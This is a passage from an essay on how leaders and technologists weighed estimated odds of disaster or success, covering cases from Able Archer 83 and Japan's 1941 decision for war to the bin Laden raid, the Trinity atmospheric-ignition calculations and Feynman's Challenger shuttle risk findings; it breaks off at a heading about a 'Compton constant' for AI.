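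The Board did not follow its own advice, since it gave no odds, even rough ones, that Able Archer could have led to war. It called the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge". It interviewed American and British officials and urged the government to question Soviet ones next.

The public could not read any of this for decades. An appeals panel declassified the Board's report in 2015, and State Department historians published Perroots's letter in 2021. The CIA then persuaded a court that it could withhold its own copy of the letter, even though the text was already public. The National Security Archive reported that the State Department deleted 15 pages on Able Archer, including the letter, from its official history in 2025.

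### Nate Jones and Simon Miles

Nate Jones, who has spent years obtaining these documents for the National Security Archive, argues that the exercise could have led to nuclear war. The Archive says his book shows that NATO simulated a nuclear launch so realistically that it provoked an unparalleled Warsaw Pact response. He and his colleagues treat the Board's report as the strongest evidence, because the Board had access to all the American intelligence files. Their view also has support from a Soviet colonel, who wrote in a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff in February 1984 that the 1983 NATO exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for a large-scale attack.

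The historian Simon Miles takes the opposite view in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article in the Journal of Cold War Studies. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that Soviet officials understood that Able Archer was an exercise and that the near-war is a myth. In the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), another sceptic replies to Nate Jones that none of the cases in a letter by Jones has a firm date within the exercise. The Board had claimed that American aircraft practised taxiing out of hangars with dummy warheads during Able Archer, but the same critic points out that it had only been told this and gave no dates.

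Nate Jones seems right that the alert happened and that fear of an American first strike was real in parts of the Soviet government. The RYaN programme, the KGB's messages and the costs that Casey listed are hard to explain as pretence, especially since the Soviets kept many of the measures secret. But these facts don't show that anyone in the Politburo considered launching a nuclear attack that week. The colonel could have meant that NATO's exercises made a future surprise attack easier to hide, without thinking that one was under way. Officers can also arm aircraft as a precaution against something they consider very unlikely.

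The CIA's own later analysis endorsed neither view. It left open how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created or used the scare for their own ends, and how far they truly feared imminent war. That still seems the most defensible position on the top leaders, and the Soviet records that might settle the question are mostly closed.

### Judging leaders who did not know

The disagreement between Nate Jones and Miles greatly affects any estimate of the risk. For Able Archer to end in nuclear war, Soviet commanders had to take the threat seriously, something, such as a matching American alert, had to seem to confirm it, and the Soviet leadership then had to strike. If the chances of these steps were 30%, 20% and 5%, each given the one before, the overall risk would be 0.3%. Tripling each chance would raise the total to about 8%, and cutting each to a third would lower it to about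 0.01%. The declassified record is not precise enough to choose among these figures.

Even an exact figure for the chance of war would not show that Reagan or Thatcher was reckless, because a leader's decision to go ahead reveals something about their values only if they had some idea of the risk. If the true chance was 8%, Reagan did not accept that risk in November 1983, just as someone who drives a car without knowing its brakes are faulty has not accepted the danger. Kennedy did think war was possible, so he can be judged on what he chose.

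A risk reconstructed afterward can still show that a government was badly prepared to notice danger. It is better evidence about the analysts who did not compare American and Soviet moves, and the officials who sent the British ambassador away, than about the president's willingness to take risks. What a leader could have learned by asking also matters. Reagan had some reason to ask how an exercise would look from Moscow, because Andropov had warned of miscalculation in June 1983 and, by McFarlane's account, Reagan had already heard about the fears there.

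After Able Archer 83, some in the government thought it wise to warn the Soviets before future nuclear exercises, according to a senior intelligence official's memorandum of March 1984. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the secretary of defense, cautioned that others might see another exercise, Night Train 84, as a sign of intent to use nuclear weapons.

Jones and colleagues report that towards the end of the scare, Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow, Arthur Hartman, whether Soviet leaders really feared the Americans or "all the huffing and puffing" was just propaganda. The Board later wanted analysts to answer such questions with rough odds. Even a guess that there was a one in five chance the fear was real would have given Reagan a reason to treat the next exercise as a risk.

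## Odds given to leaders before they chose

In the four cases below, advisers gave a leader odds, in words or numbers, before the leader chose. Reagan had no estimate of the danger in November 1983. Hindsight is less likely to have shaped the advisers' estimates because they came before the decision, though some survive only in later accounts by people who heard them.

| Decision | What the leader heard | Choice | Result |
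|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Good chances in an early sea battle, no means of forcing an end to the war | War | Early victories, then defeat in 1945 |
| Bay of Pigs landing, 1961 | A "fair chance" of ultimate success | Land the exiles without open American intervention | Cuban forces beat them within three days |
| Raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected home, 2011 | Between 30% and 95% that he lived there | Raid | American commandos found and killed him |
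| Support for Ukraine, autumn 2022 | A 50% chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine trapped an army at Kherson | Keep sending arms and warn Moscow | The Russians withdrew and used no nuclear weapon |

### Japan, 1941

By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years. In July its troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony, and the United States responded by cutting off trade, including oil. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted to meet President Roosevelt to settle the dispute. The army's general staff wanted to break off the talks and fight.

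On 5 September Konoe showed Emperor Hirohito a draft policy that combined diplomacy with preparations for war. According to Konoe's memoirs, printed in the hearings of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, Hirohito then asked General Hajime Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, how long a war with the United States would last. Sugiyama replied that he expected to finish operations in the South Pacific in about three months. Hirohito reminded him that as war minister in 1937 he had expected to finish the war in China in about one month.

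Emperor Hirohito was checking General Sugiyama's calibration, although he had only one past forecast to judge it by. If Sugiyama's forecast of three months for the Pacific was wrong by the same factor as his forecast for China, the war there would last more than 12 years. Hirohito asked whether he was certain of the three months, and Sugiyama hung his head.

Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, stepped in to help him by comparing Japan to a gravely ill patient. He gave no odds, but said the patient might slowly decline without an operation, while an operation would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope.

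The next day the country's leaders met in the emperor's presence at an Imperial Conference. Nagano's statement, in ibiblio's *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, is better evidence than Konoe's memoirs because it dates from the time of the decision. Nagano thought the chances favoured Japan if the American and British fleets fought a decisive battle within reach of Japanese land-based aircraft. But he expected the enemy to use its greater industrial strength to fight a long war, which was "what we least desire". He thought Japan could neither conquer the enemy nor break its will to fight, and that the best plan was to quickly seize and hold areas rich in natural resources. After that, the outcome would depend mostly on the nation's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world.

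Nagano never combined these judgments into a chance of winning the war. An overall figure would have been low, because he expected the kind of war Japan was least able to sustain.

Nagano argued for fighting soon because Japan's oil was running down every day and, by the second half of 1942, American preparations would be hard to match. The decision rule requires this kind of comparison, but Nagano compared fighting soon with fighting later. He said that his views rested "solely on the assumption that war cannot be avoided".

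Suppose Japan had a 20% chance of avoiding defeat if it fought at once and a 5% chance if it fought a year later. Fighting at once would then be better than fighting later. But if Japan could have had peace by withdrawing from China, its leaders also had to decide whether staying there was worth an 80% risk of defeat. Nagano's assumption left out this choice, which was at least worth examining because, by Konoe's account, the troops in China were the main obstacle in the talks with Washington.

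At the imperial conference of 6 September 1941, Hirohito read out a poem by his grandfather about all people being brothers, and both chiefs of staff assured him that they put diplomacy first. The conference still agreed that Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" if there was no prospect of diplomatic success by early October, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. On 24 September the two chiefs asked for a decision by 15 October at the latest, according to a US Army history on ibiblio.

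Konoe tried once more at his home on 12 October, arguing that clearer Japanese proposals might still bring a settlement. Hideki Tojo, the war minister, saw no prospect of one. Koshiro Oikawa, the navy minister, gave no clear opinion and left the decision to Konoe, according to JACAR, a Japanese government archive. Konoe resigned four days later, and Tojo replaced him.

The historian Moriyama explains that the cabinet could not make a decision if even one member disagreed, and that the prime minister had no authority to lead it. That made it hard for Konoe to impose a settlement, but it also gave a member with doubts some power to obstruct a war. Oikawa might at least have delayed the war by saying openly what Nagano's statement implied about a long war.

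The final decision came on 1 December. In *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter of US Army history, Morton calls the story a "drama of national suicide" and says few fateful decisions are so well documented. Nobutaka Ike later translated the records of the year's policy conferences in a book also called *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The American defence scholar Jeffrey Record asks whether the Japanese recognised the odds against them and finds it natural to presume they were irrational. Nagano's statement is strong evidence that they knew the main reason to expect defeat.

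Hirohito's doubts may also have been weaker than Konoe's memoirs suggest. The Christian Science Monitor's *New memo reveals Japanese leaders' thoughts on eve of Pearl Harbor* describes an account of Tojo's meeting with the emperor just before the attack. The historian Takahisa Furukawa thinks it supports the view that the emperor was less worried about war with the United States than people once thought. Konoe had failed to prevent the war, so he had a reason to present himself and the emperor as its opponents.

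On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. The early conquests went much as Nagano had hoped, but a long war followed, as he had feared. Japan's leaders had heard a sound estimate and set it aside because they believed waiting was worse.

### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

In a memorandum of 3 February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles. The memorandum, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, ends a long list of reservations with the famous words "fair chance".

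The exiles had about 826 ground troops, while Cuba had an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000. The landing force had no amphibious training. The Chiefs called its supply plans "marginal at best" and said they would fail against moderate, determined resistance. If the Cubans had jets and anti-aircraft missiles, the air strikes could also fail. The Chiefs admitted that they had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports. McNamara later recalled that the Chiefs had thought the plan "marginal". He may have been remembering a word he had read at the time, though the Chiefs had used it only about supplies and the people handling them.

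The Chiefs were fairly optimistic about the landing itself. Their "fair chance" referred to ultimate success, which they said would depend on political factors, meaning a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Without either, they expected the Cuban army to eventually destroy the beachhead. So their most quoted judgment was about Cuban politics, on which they had no special expertise.

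The officer responsible for the phrase reportedly said later that it meant odds of about three to one against, or a 25% chance, which is "probably not" on Sherman Kent's scale. A reader who took "fair" to mean slightly better than even would have thought success more than twice as likely as the Chiefs did. But the officer gave this explanation after the landing had failed, when anyone involved in the verdict had reason to remember having doubts. The memorandum's reservations make 25% plausible but don't prove that anyone had that number in mind.

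By April, Kennedy was also considering a different plan from the one the Chiefs had rated. They had assessed a landing near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast. If the exiles lost the beachhead, they would retreat into the nearby mountains and join the guerrillas, which the Chiefs counted as an advantage. Kennedy thought this plan too conspicuous, and the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. The new site was surrounded by swamp and about 80 miles from the same mountains, so the Chiefs' earlier rating was poor evidence about it.

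Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the operation, argued against stopping it in a memorandum that the A-Mark Foundation quotes. He warned that exiles sent home would provide "honey for the press bees". He thought the operation was the last chance to bring down Fidel Castro without open American force or a full embargo, and he gave the exiles "a good chance" of overthrowing him or at least starting a damaging civil war. He wrote that any embarrassment to the United States might well be smaller than the harm from leaving Castro in power.

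Bissell compared going ahead with cancelling, a comparison Nagano had made only in part. But the project was his own, and "good" suggests better odds than "fair". On 4 April he presented the plan to Kennedy and nearly all the senior advisers, according to Time's *How the Cuban Invasion Failed*. Senator William Fulbright, the only outsider there, opposed it on moral grounds.

The exiles landed on 17 April, and within two days they were losing. Advisers told Kennedy that the force was doomed without American military help. He refused, although he knew that this meant capture or death for some 1,400 men. According to the Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, he feared that if he sent help, the Soviet Union might move on Berlin or a chain of events might lead to a third world war.

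Kennedy seems to have treated the risks of his two choices quite differently. The landing risked lives and reputation, and a gamble with limited losses can be worth taking at a 25% chance of success. Open intervention might have started a world war, and he held back even though the chance of that was surely far smaller than the landing's 75% chance of failure. The decision rule can justify both choices. But refusing to intervene also ruled out large reinforcements, one of the Chiefs' two routes to success, so the true odds of the landing he approved were lower than whatever "fair" had meant. He also seems not to have counted the landing's effect on Khrushchev, who later said he sent missiles to Cuba because he feared another attack.

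Nothing Kennedy is known to have said at the time shows whether he would have stopped the plan if given a figure of 25%, so the failure can't be confidently blamed on one vague word. The vagueness did make it easier for him to overlook how much the plan depended on an uprising.

### The bin Laden raid, 2011

In September 2010 the CIA told President Barack Obama that someone important, possibly al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden, was hiding in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The debate over whether it was bin Laden continued through about 40 intelligence reviews, according to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014).

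At a meeting in March 2011, the leader of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that he was in the Abbottabad compound as high as 95%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he finally put the odds at about 50/50.

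They argue that he should not have been confused, and explain why with urns of marbles. Suppose 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in another, and a person draws from one of them without knowing which it is. The chance of a red marble is 60%, the average of the two. A decision-maker given two equally believable estimates, 40% and 80%, is in the same position and should choose as if the chance were 60%.

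The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above Obama's 50%. The lowest estimate came from a "red team", a group of analysts told to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight. The average of the other three is 78%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that Obama leaned towards the low figures out of caution, or fell back on 50/50 as people often do when a question is complicated. They argue that cautious leaders should reflect their caution in the value they place on the outcomes, such as the harm of raiding the wrong house, without changing the probability.

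Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. If each had found a different clue pointing to bin Laden, the combined probability should be higher than the average. Morell said that everyone had the same information and that their estimates differed because of past experience. His own caution came from 2002, when he took part in the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The search team's leader may have had the opposite bias, either from closeness to the evidence or from a wish to persuade the president to act.

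The economist John Kay thinks this reading of Obama is wrong. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, he cites Obama's later remark that the advisers had offered "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay thinks Obama meant that he didn't know whether bin Laden was there and would have to decide anyway, not that he was estimating a probability.

Obama's own figures fit Kay's view fairly well. A week after the raid he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, according to a WUSF programme (2014). In his memoir he said 50-50, according to The Express Tribune's *Obama was '50-50' certain about OBL's presence in Abbottabad*. Since he moved between the two figures, he probably wasn't attached to either. But they still gave some information about the odds, because he can't have thought the chance was 5%.

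Accounts of the odds others gave also differ. Days after the raid, emptywheel's *Obama Took Big Risk in Deciding to Go After Bin Laden* (2011) quoted the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had put the odds at about 40% when he spoke to the White House. Ten years later, in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, recalled Leiter giving a range of 40% to 60%. McRaven remembered hearing the 40% and thinking, "this mission's off".

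The mission went ahead because its value was high enough to justify it at any of these probabilities. If Obama thought finding bin Laden would be twice as good as raiding the wrong house would be bad, the raid was worthwhile at any probability above one in three. Every estimate he heard except the very lowest was above that, so settling whether the probability was 50% or 69% would not have changed the decision.

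Doubt about who lived in the compound probably influenced how the Americans attacked. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* explains that bombing the compound would have endangered the neighbours, and that a drone strike might have killed someone without showing who it was. Only a raid could establish who was there. If Obama had been 99% sure, the case for an air strike would have been stronger.

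Waiting was a real alternative, but it had drawbacks. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to tell leaders how far an estimate might move with more intelligence. Suppose the odds are 70% today. Waiting is valuable if there is a 50% chance of learning the truth within a month, but not if the estimate will only drift between 60% and 80%. By late April the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, was saying that the agency had probably reached the limit of what it could learn soon.

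McRaven wanted a dark night, and he expected the summer heat to ground his heavily loaded helicopters for about four months after mid-May. Waiting that long risked a leak. Obama gave the order on 29 April, and the commandos killed bin Laden on 1 May, Washington time. Bin Laden's presence is only weak evidence about who had judged the odds best, since it favours the 95% estimate over the 40% one by about 2.4 to one.

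All these figures estimated the chance that bin Laden was living in the house, so they don't show how large a risk of catastrophe Obama accepted when he approved the raid. McRaven's force had to fly 162 miles into a nuclear-armed country and land about a mile from a police station and three or four miles from an infantry battalion. Obama told him to be ready to fight his way out. McRaven describes detailed plans for such a battle, with aircraft waiting across the Afghan border, but he doesn't mention anyone estimating how likely one was.

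### Ukraine, 2022

Of the four estimates, only the one from the war in Ukraine was for a catastrophe. In April 2022, two months after the Russian invasion, CIA director William Burns said that military setbacks might tempt Vladimir Putin to use a low-yield nuclear weapon. He said that nobody could take the threat lightly, although the agency had seen little practical evidence of preparations (Axios, *CIA director*, 2022).

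By late September Ukrainian troops had recaptured much of the north-east and were pressing on Kherson, a southern city where Russian troops had a wide river behind them. Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports an American intelligence assessment from that time. The assessment gave a 50% chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded 30,000 Russian troops there, according to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, read the assessment "with dread". In a review of the book, the historian David Garrow (2024) quotes its claim that the intelligence came from "highly sensitive, credible conversations inside the Kremlin".

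Retellings often omit the condition attached to the 50% estimate. The headline of *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%* leaves it out, though the article includes it. CBS News' *Bob Woodward on "War"* gives 50% as the chance of nuclear use if the Russian retreat became a rout. Peter Bergen (2024) applies the figure to possible use at any time during the conflict. If the chance of an encirclement was one in five, a 50% chance of nuclear use after one adds only ten percentage points to the overall risk.

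On 6 October Biden told Democratic donors that he didn't believe anyone could easily use a tactical nuclear weapon without ending up with Armageddon. He was judging the chance that one weapon on a battlefield would escalate to general nuclear war. That escalation accounts for most of the difference between a terrible event and the end of civilisation, but the intelligence estimate, as Woodward reports it, does not cover it. If the chance of escalation was 10%, the encirclement route carried a 1% risk of general nuclear war. If Biden was right that escalation was close to certain, the risk was nearly 10%.

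The American government warned Moscow in public and in private. On 25 September Sullivan said that Russia would face "catastrophic consequences" and that American officials had spelled these out to the Russians in the preceding days, according to a New York Times report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2022). On 14 November Burns met his Russian counterpart, Sergei Naryshkin, in Ankara to dissuade Russia from using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* reports that Sullivan had also been talking to two of Putin's senior officials for months. Throughout, American and allied agencies saw no sign of imminent nuclear use and no reason to change the readiness of American nuclear forces.

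Biden kept sending arms to Ukraine, though he held back long-range missiles until the following year, so the 50% estimate may have changed the diplomacy but not the main policy. Even the effect on diplomacy is uncertain, because Woodward dates the estimate only to late September and the warnings may have started earlier. But *Excerpts From 'War'* describes Sullivan and his deputy, Jon Finer, "in overdrive" over the estimate, which at least suggests that it made their efforts more urgent.

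Burns later defended the policy. In September 2024 he said there had been "a genuine risk" in the autumn of 2022, but that the West should not be "unnecessarily intimidated" by a bully's threats, NBC Boston reported. He also urged continued support for Ukraine, according to UNN's *in the fall of 2022 there was a real risk*. His position is defensible, because cutting off the arms might have shown Putin that nuclear threats work. But Burns was speaking two years later about a policy he had helped carry out.

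Russia withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 before Ukraine could trap its army, so the condition in the estimate was never met. The absence of a nuclear strike is therefore not evidence that the 50% was too high. The warnings may have helped prevent a strike, or Putin may never have been close to ordering one.

The figure is also less certain than the others, because it comes from a journalist's account two years later and the assessment is still secret. Peter Bergen notes that Jim Sciutto of CNN had published similar details in March 2024, which lends some support. But both accounts may rely on the same officials, who had an interest in showing that they had handled a grave danger well.

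### The cost of holding back

In the first three cases, someone argued that holding back was riskier than acting. Nagano cited the oil, Bissell the exiles who would talk, and McRaven the weather. Burns's warning against being intimidated was vaguer, but it was also an argument against holding back. Such arguments can be right, because doing nothing is sometimes the more dangerous course.

The arguments differed in how easily others could check them. Anyone could look up the phases of the moon and the summer temperatures in Abbottabad. Japan's oil stocks really were shrinking, but that made war urgent only for people who had already ruled out concessions. Bissell's prediction that this was the last chance to remove Castro easily was harder to test, and the officials best placed to judge it worked for the agency that had drawn up the plan. Nobody can check whether cutting off arms to Ukraine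 would have encouraged Putin to make more threats, because the cutoff never happened.

None of these advisers is on record as putting a number on the consequences of not acting. Some of the odds they gave for acting were precise to within a few points, but they described the alternative only in phrases such as a sick patient or a last chance. An operation with a 30% chance of success sounds reasonable if the patient is dying, so whoever describes the patient's condition can strongly influence the decision. Hirohito closely questioned the general's estimate of three months, but in Konoe's account nobody asked Nagano how fast Japan's position was worsening or whether it had another option.

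These cases are a poor sample for judging whether leaders listen to odds. All four are decisions to act or to carry on, and leaders who act usually think that holding back would be worse. All four are also famous as disasters or triumphs, and three come from the United States, whose officials talk to journalists and whose archives eventually open. Three of the four estimates were of the chance of success, so they are only a rough guide to how a leader responds to odds of catastrophe.

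Leaders who hear bad odds and hold back leave much less evidence. Historians know about Kennedy's refusal to send American forces to the Bay of Pigs because the landing he had already approved was failing in public. If he had cancelled it in March, few people would now know what odds he had heard. If a hundred leaders hear bad odds and 96 of them stop, a historian who studies only the other four will wrongly conclude that leaders ignore the odds.

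## Risks calculated by the builders of a technology

Most of the odds in those four cases were for success. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb and the engineers behind the space shuttle instead estimated the chance of disaster, using physics or flight records.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 about eight physicists were working on the theory of the atomic bomb at Berkeley, including Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built it. Bethe told the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Edward Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory.

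Teller worried that a bomb would heat some air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, that the energy released would heat the next layer of air, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Most of the air is nitrogen. Its nuclei repel one another because they all carry a positive charge, so they can fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires an enormous temperature.

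The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the energy is lost through electrons, which come loose from their atoms in such hot air. Nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and the air cools.

Bethe did a first calculation in 1942 and found ignition of the atmosphere "incredibly unlikely". At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. In August 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in report LA-602. They deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every hard enough collision between nitrogen nuclei led to fusion, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most powerful reaction they thought common enough to matter.

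Even on these assumptions, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. At about 35 billion degrees, the losses were 60 times the gains, according to *Manhattan District History*, the official account of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). The ratio fell to about 1.6 at a little over 116 billion degrees, but Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb heated the surrounding air to only about a million degrees, some 100,000 times less.

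The hot air would also have to fill a ball about 57 metres in radius. Fusion releases fast helium nuclei that travel about that far, so from a smaller ball they would carry their energy off into cold air. Heating a ball of that size to the most dangerous temperature would take about 1.5 million kilograms of nuclear explosive, completely burned, with all its energy going into the air. The Trinity bomb, which the Americans exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

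LA-602 dates from 13 months after Trinity, so nobody could have relied on the report for the test. But Hawkins and colleagues place the calculation early in the project, and Bethe told Horgan that the answer was clear beforehand. At Trinity, Bethe worried only that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. But James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of the wartime research effort, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

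### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known probability for this danger appeared in a 1959 article in The American Weekly, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the main passages. Compton told Buck that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind". According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

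If Buck reported this correctly, Compton set his risk threshold before he knew the result, which neither Kennedy nor Obama is known to have done. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a leader to decide first and then find the risk acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million came to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That was a small number compared with the war's death toll, but it leaves out everyone who would never have been born.

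The story's other claim, that a calculation put the odds at slightly less than three in a million, is almost certainly wrong. The physicists calculated ratios of energy lost to energy gained, such as 60 and 1.6, which can't be converted into a probability. After the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In his interview with Horgan, Bethe said that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one.

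Like Kennedy's odds, Compton's have changed in the retelling. Horgan gives them as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure, and says that Compton used them to approve the test. A 2025 Guardian article, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, makes the same two changes. Buck wrote about a decision to continue the project. Compton apparently faced that decision in 1942, when the Americans feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, so a threshold based on the fear of Nazi rule would have needed revising by then.

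Later work supports Bethe on the physics. Roger Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported new calculations by the Livermore weapons laboratory, which he directed. His staff modelled a 375-megaton explosion, assuming that nitrogen fused far more readily than measurements allowed. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. The staff also modelled a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and the reaction died out again.

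In 1945 a leader also had to allow for the chance that the physicists were wrong. To meet a threshold of three in a million, the leader had to be about 99.9997% sure of their argument, unless ignition of the atmosphere was unlikely even if the argument was wrong. The physicists had already made one large mistake. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but later found this very difficult. That error made fusion look easier than it was, so a similar error in the nitrogen calculation would have overstated the danger.

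Because Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed the worst about nitrogen, most of the remaining risk lay in some process nobody had thought of. They admitted that another, more complicated kind of burning might be possible and called further work "highly desirable". Bethe's public wording grew firmer over time. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In his 1946 article he called the bombs of the day "safe by enormous margins", but thought any improved bomb would need a detailed new calculation before testing.

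### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers at NASA, the American space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have expected to lose one shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches.

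The higher estimates were based on past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out. He thought NASA might do better than 1 in 100 with special care, but probably could not achieve 1 in 1,000. Since each shuttle had two boosters, the risk of a booster failure per flight was double these figures.

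NASA officials replied that such figures came from unmanned rockets. In a 1985 safety study, they wrote that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

Feynman made his own estimate for the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those failures came in the second half, so the engineers were fixing the problems. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, which gives a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. Problems that NASA knew about but had not solved would add to that risk.

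| Who made the estimate | Chance of the main engines causing a failure, per flight |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only unknown problems | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers at Marshall estimated the risk to be 33 times as high as did engineers at the manufacturer, which had a financial interest in selling its engines.

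Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. The chance of this was about 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. Officials who took the run of successes as proof of safety were relying on very weak evidence. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Columbia broke up in 2003 after insulating foam damaged its wing, and foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing disaster. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% at the engineers' figure and about one in a million at the managers'.

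NASA's analysts later used a detailed risk model to reassess the whole shuttle programme. They put the risk at roughly one in ten for the early flights and about one in 90 for the last ones, which suggests that even the engineers had been too optimistic at first. But the figure for the early flights may be somewhat high, because the analysts already knew which parts had failed, and at one in ten the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been only about 8%.

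### Rules that gave way to the schedule

Feynman gave two possible reasons for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. Either way, they did not get the figure by calculating the shuttle's risk.

NASA also set thresholds in advance that hardware had to meet before it could fly. Feynman found that officials relaxed these rules when engineers could not meet them in time for the launch schedule. Under the original rule for engines, two samples had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. After blades in one of the fuel pumps kept cracking, officials removed the factor of two and reset the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest point at which they had seen a crack. They pointed out that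 one set of blades had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, but two other sets run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.

The limit mattered for the schedule because Challenger was due to fly with an engine very close to it. Finally, officials stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break, which no engine had ever had.

On flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had eaten into the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it's still standing.

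The officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, a curve fitted to scattered data. Actual erosion could easily be twice what it predicted. Feynman thought the main problem with the model was that people believed its answer. At Los Alamos the physicists had used well-tested theory and assumed the worst at each uncertain step, so errors in their inputs were likely to make the bomb look more dangerous than it was. An error in the shuttle officials' curve could just as easily make the shuttle look safer than it was.

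The flights might have continued even if NASA had given an honest figure of 1 in 100. Test pilots accept large risks, and Feynman thought astronauts, like them, should know theirs. But Challenger also carried a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, and he objected that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. He did think McAuliffe knew more about the true risk than NASA's managers would have people believe. The public, which paid for the programme, also needed the true figure to decide whether it was worth the money.

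### A "Compton constant" for AI

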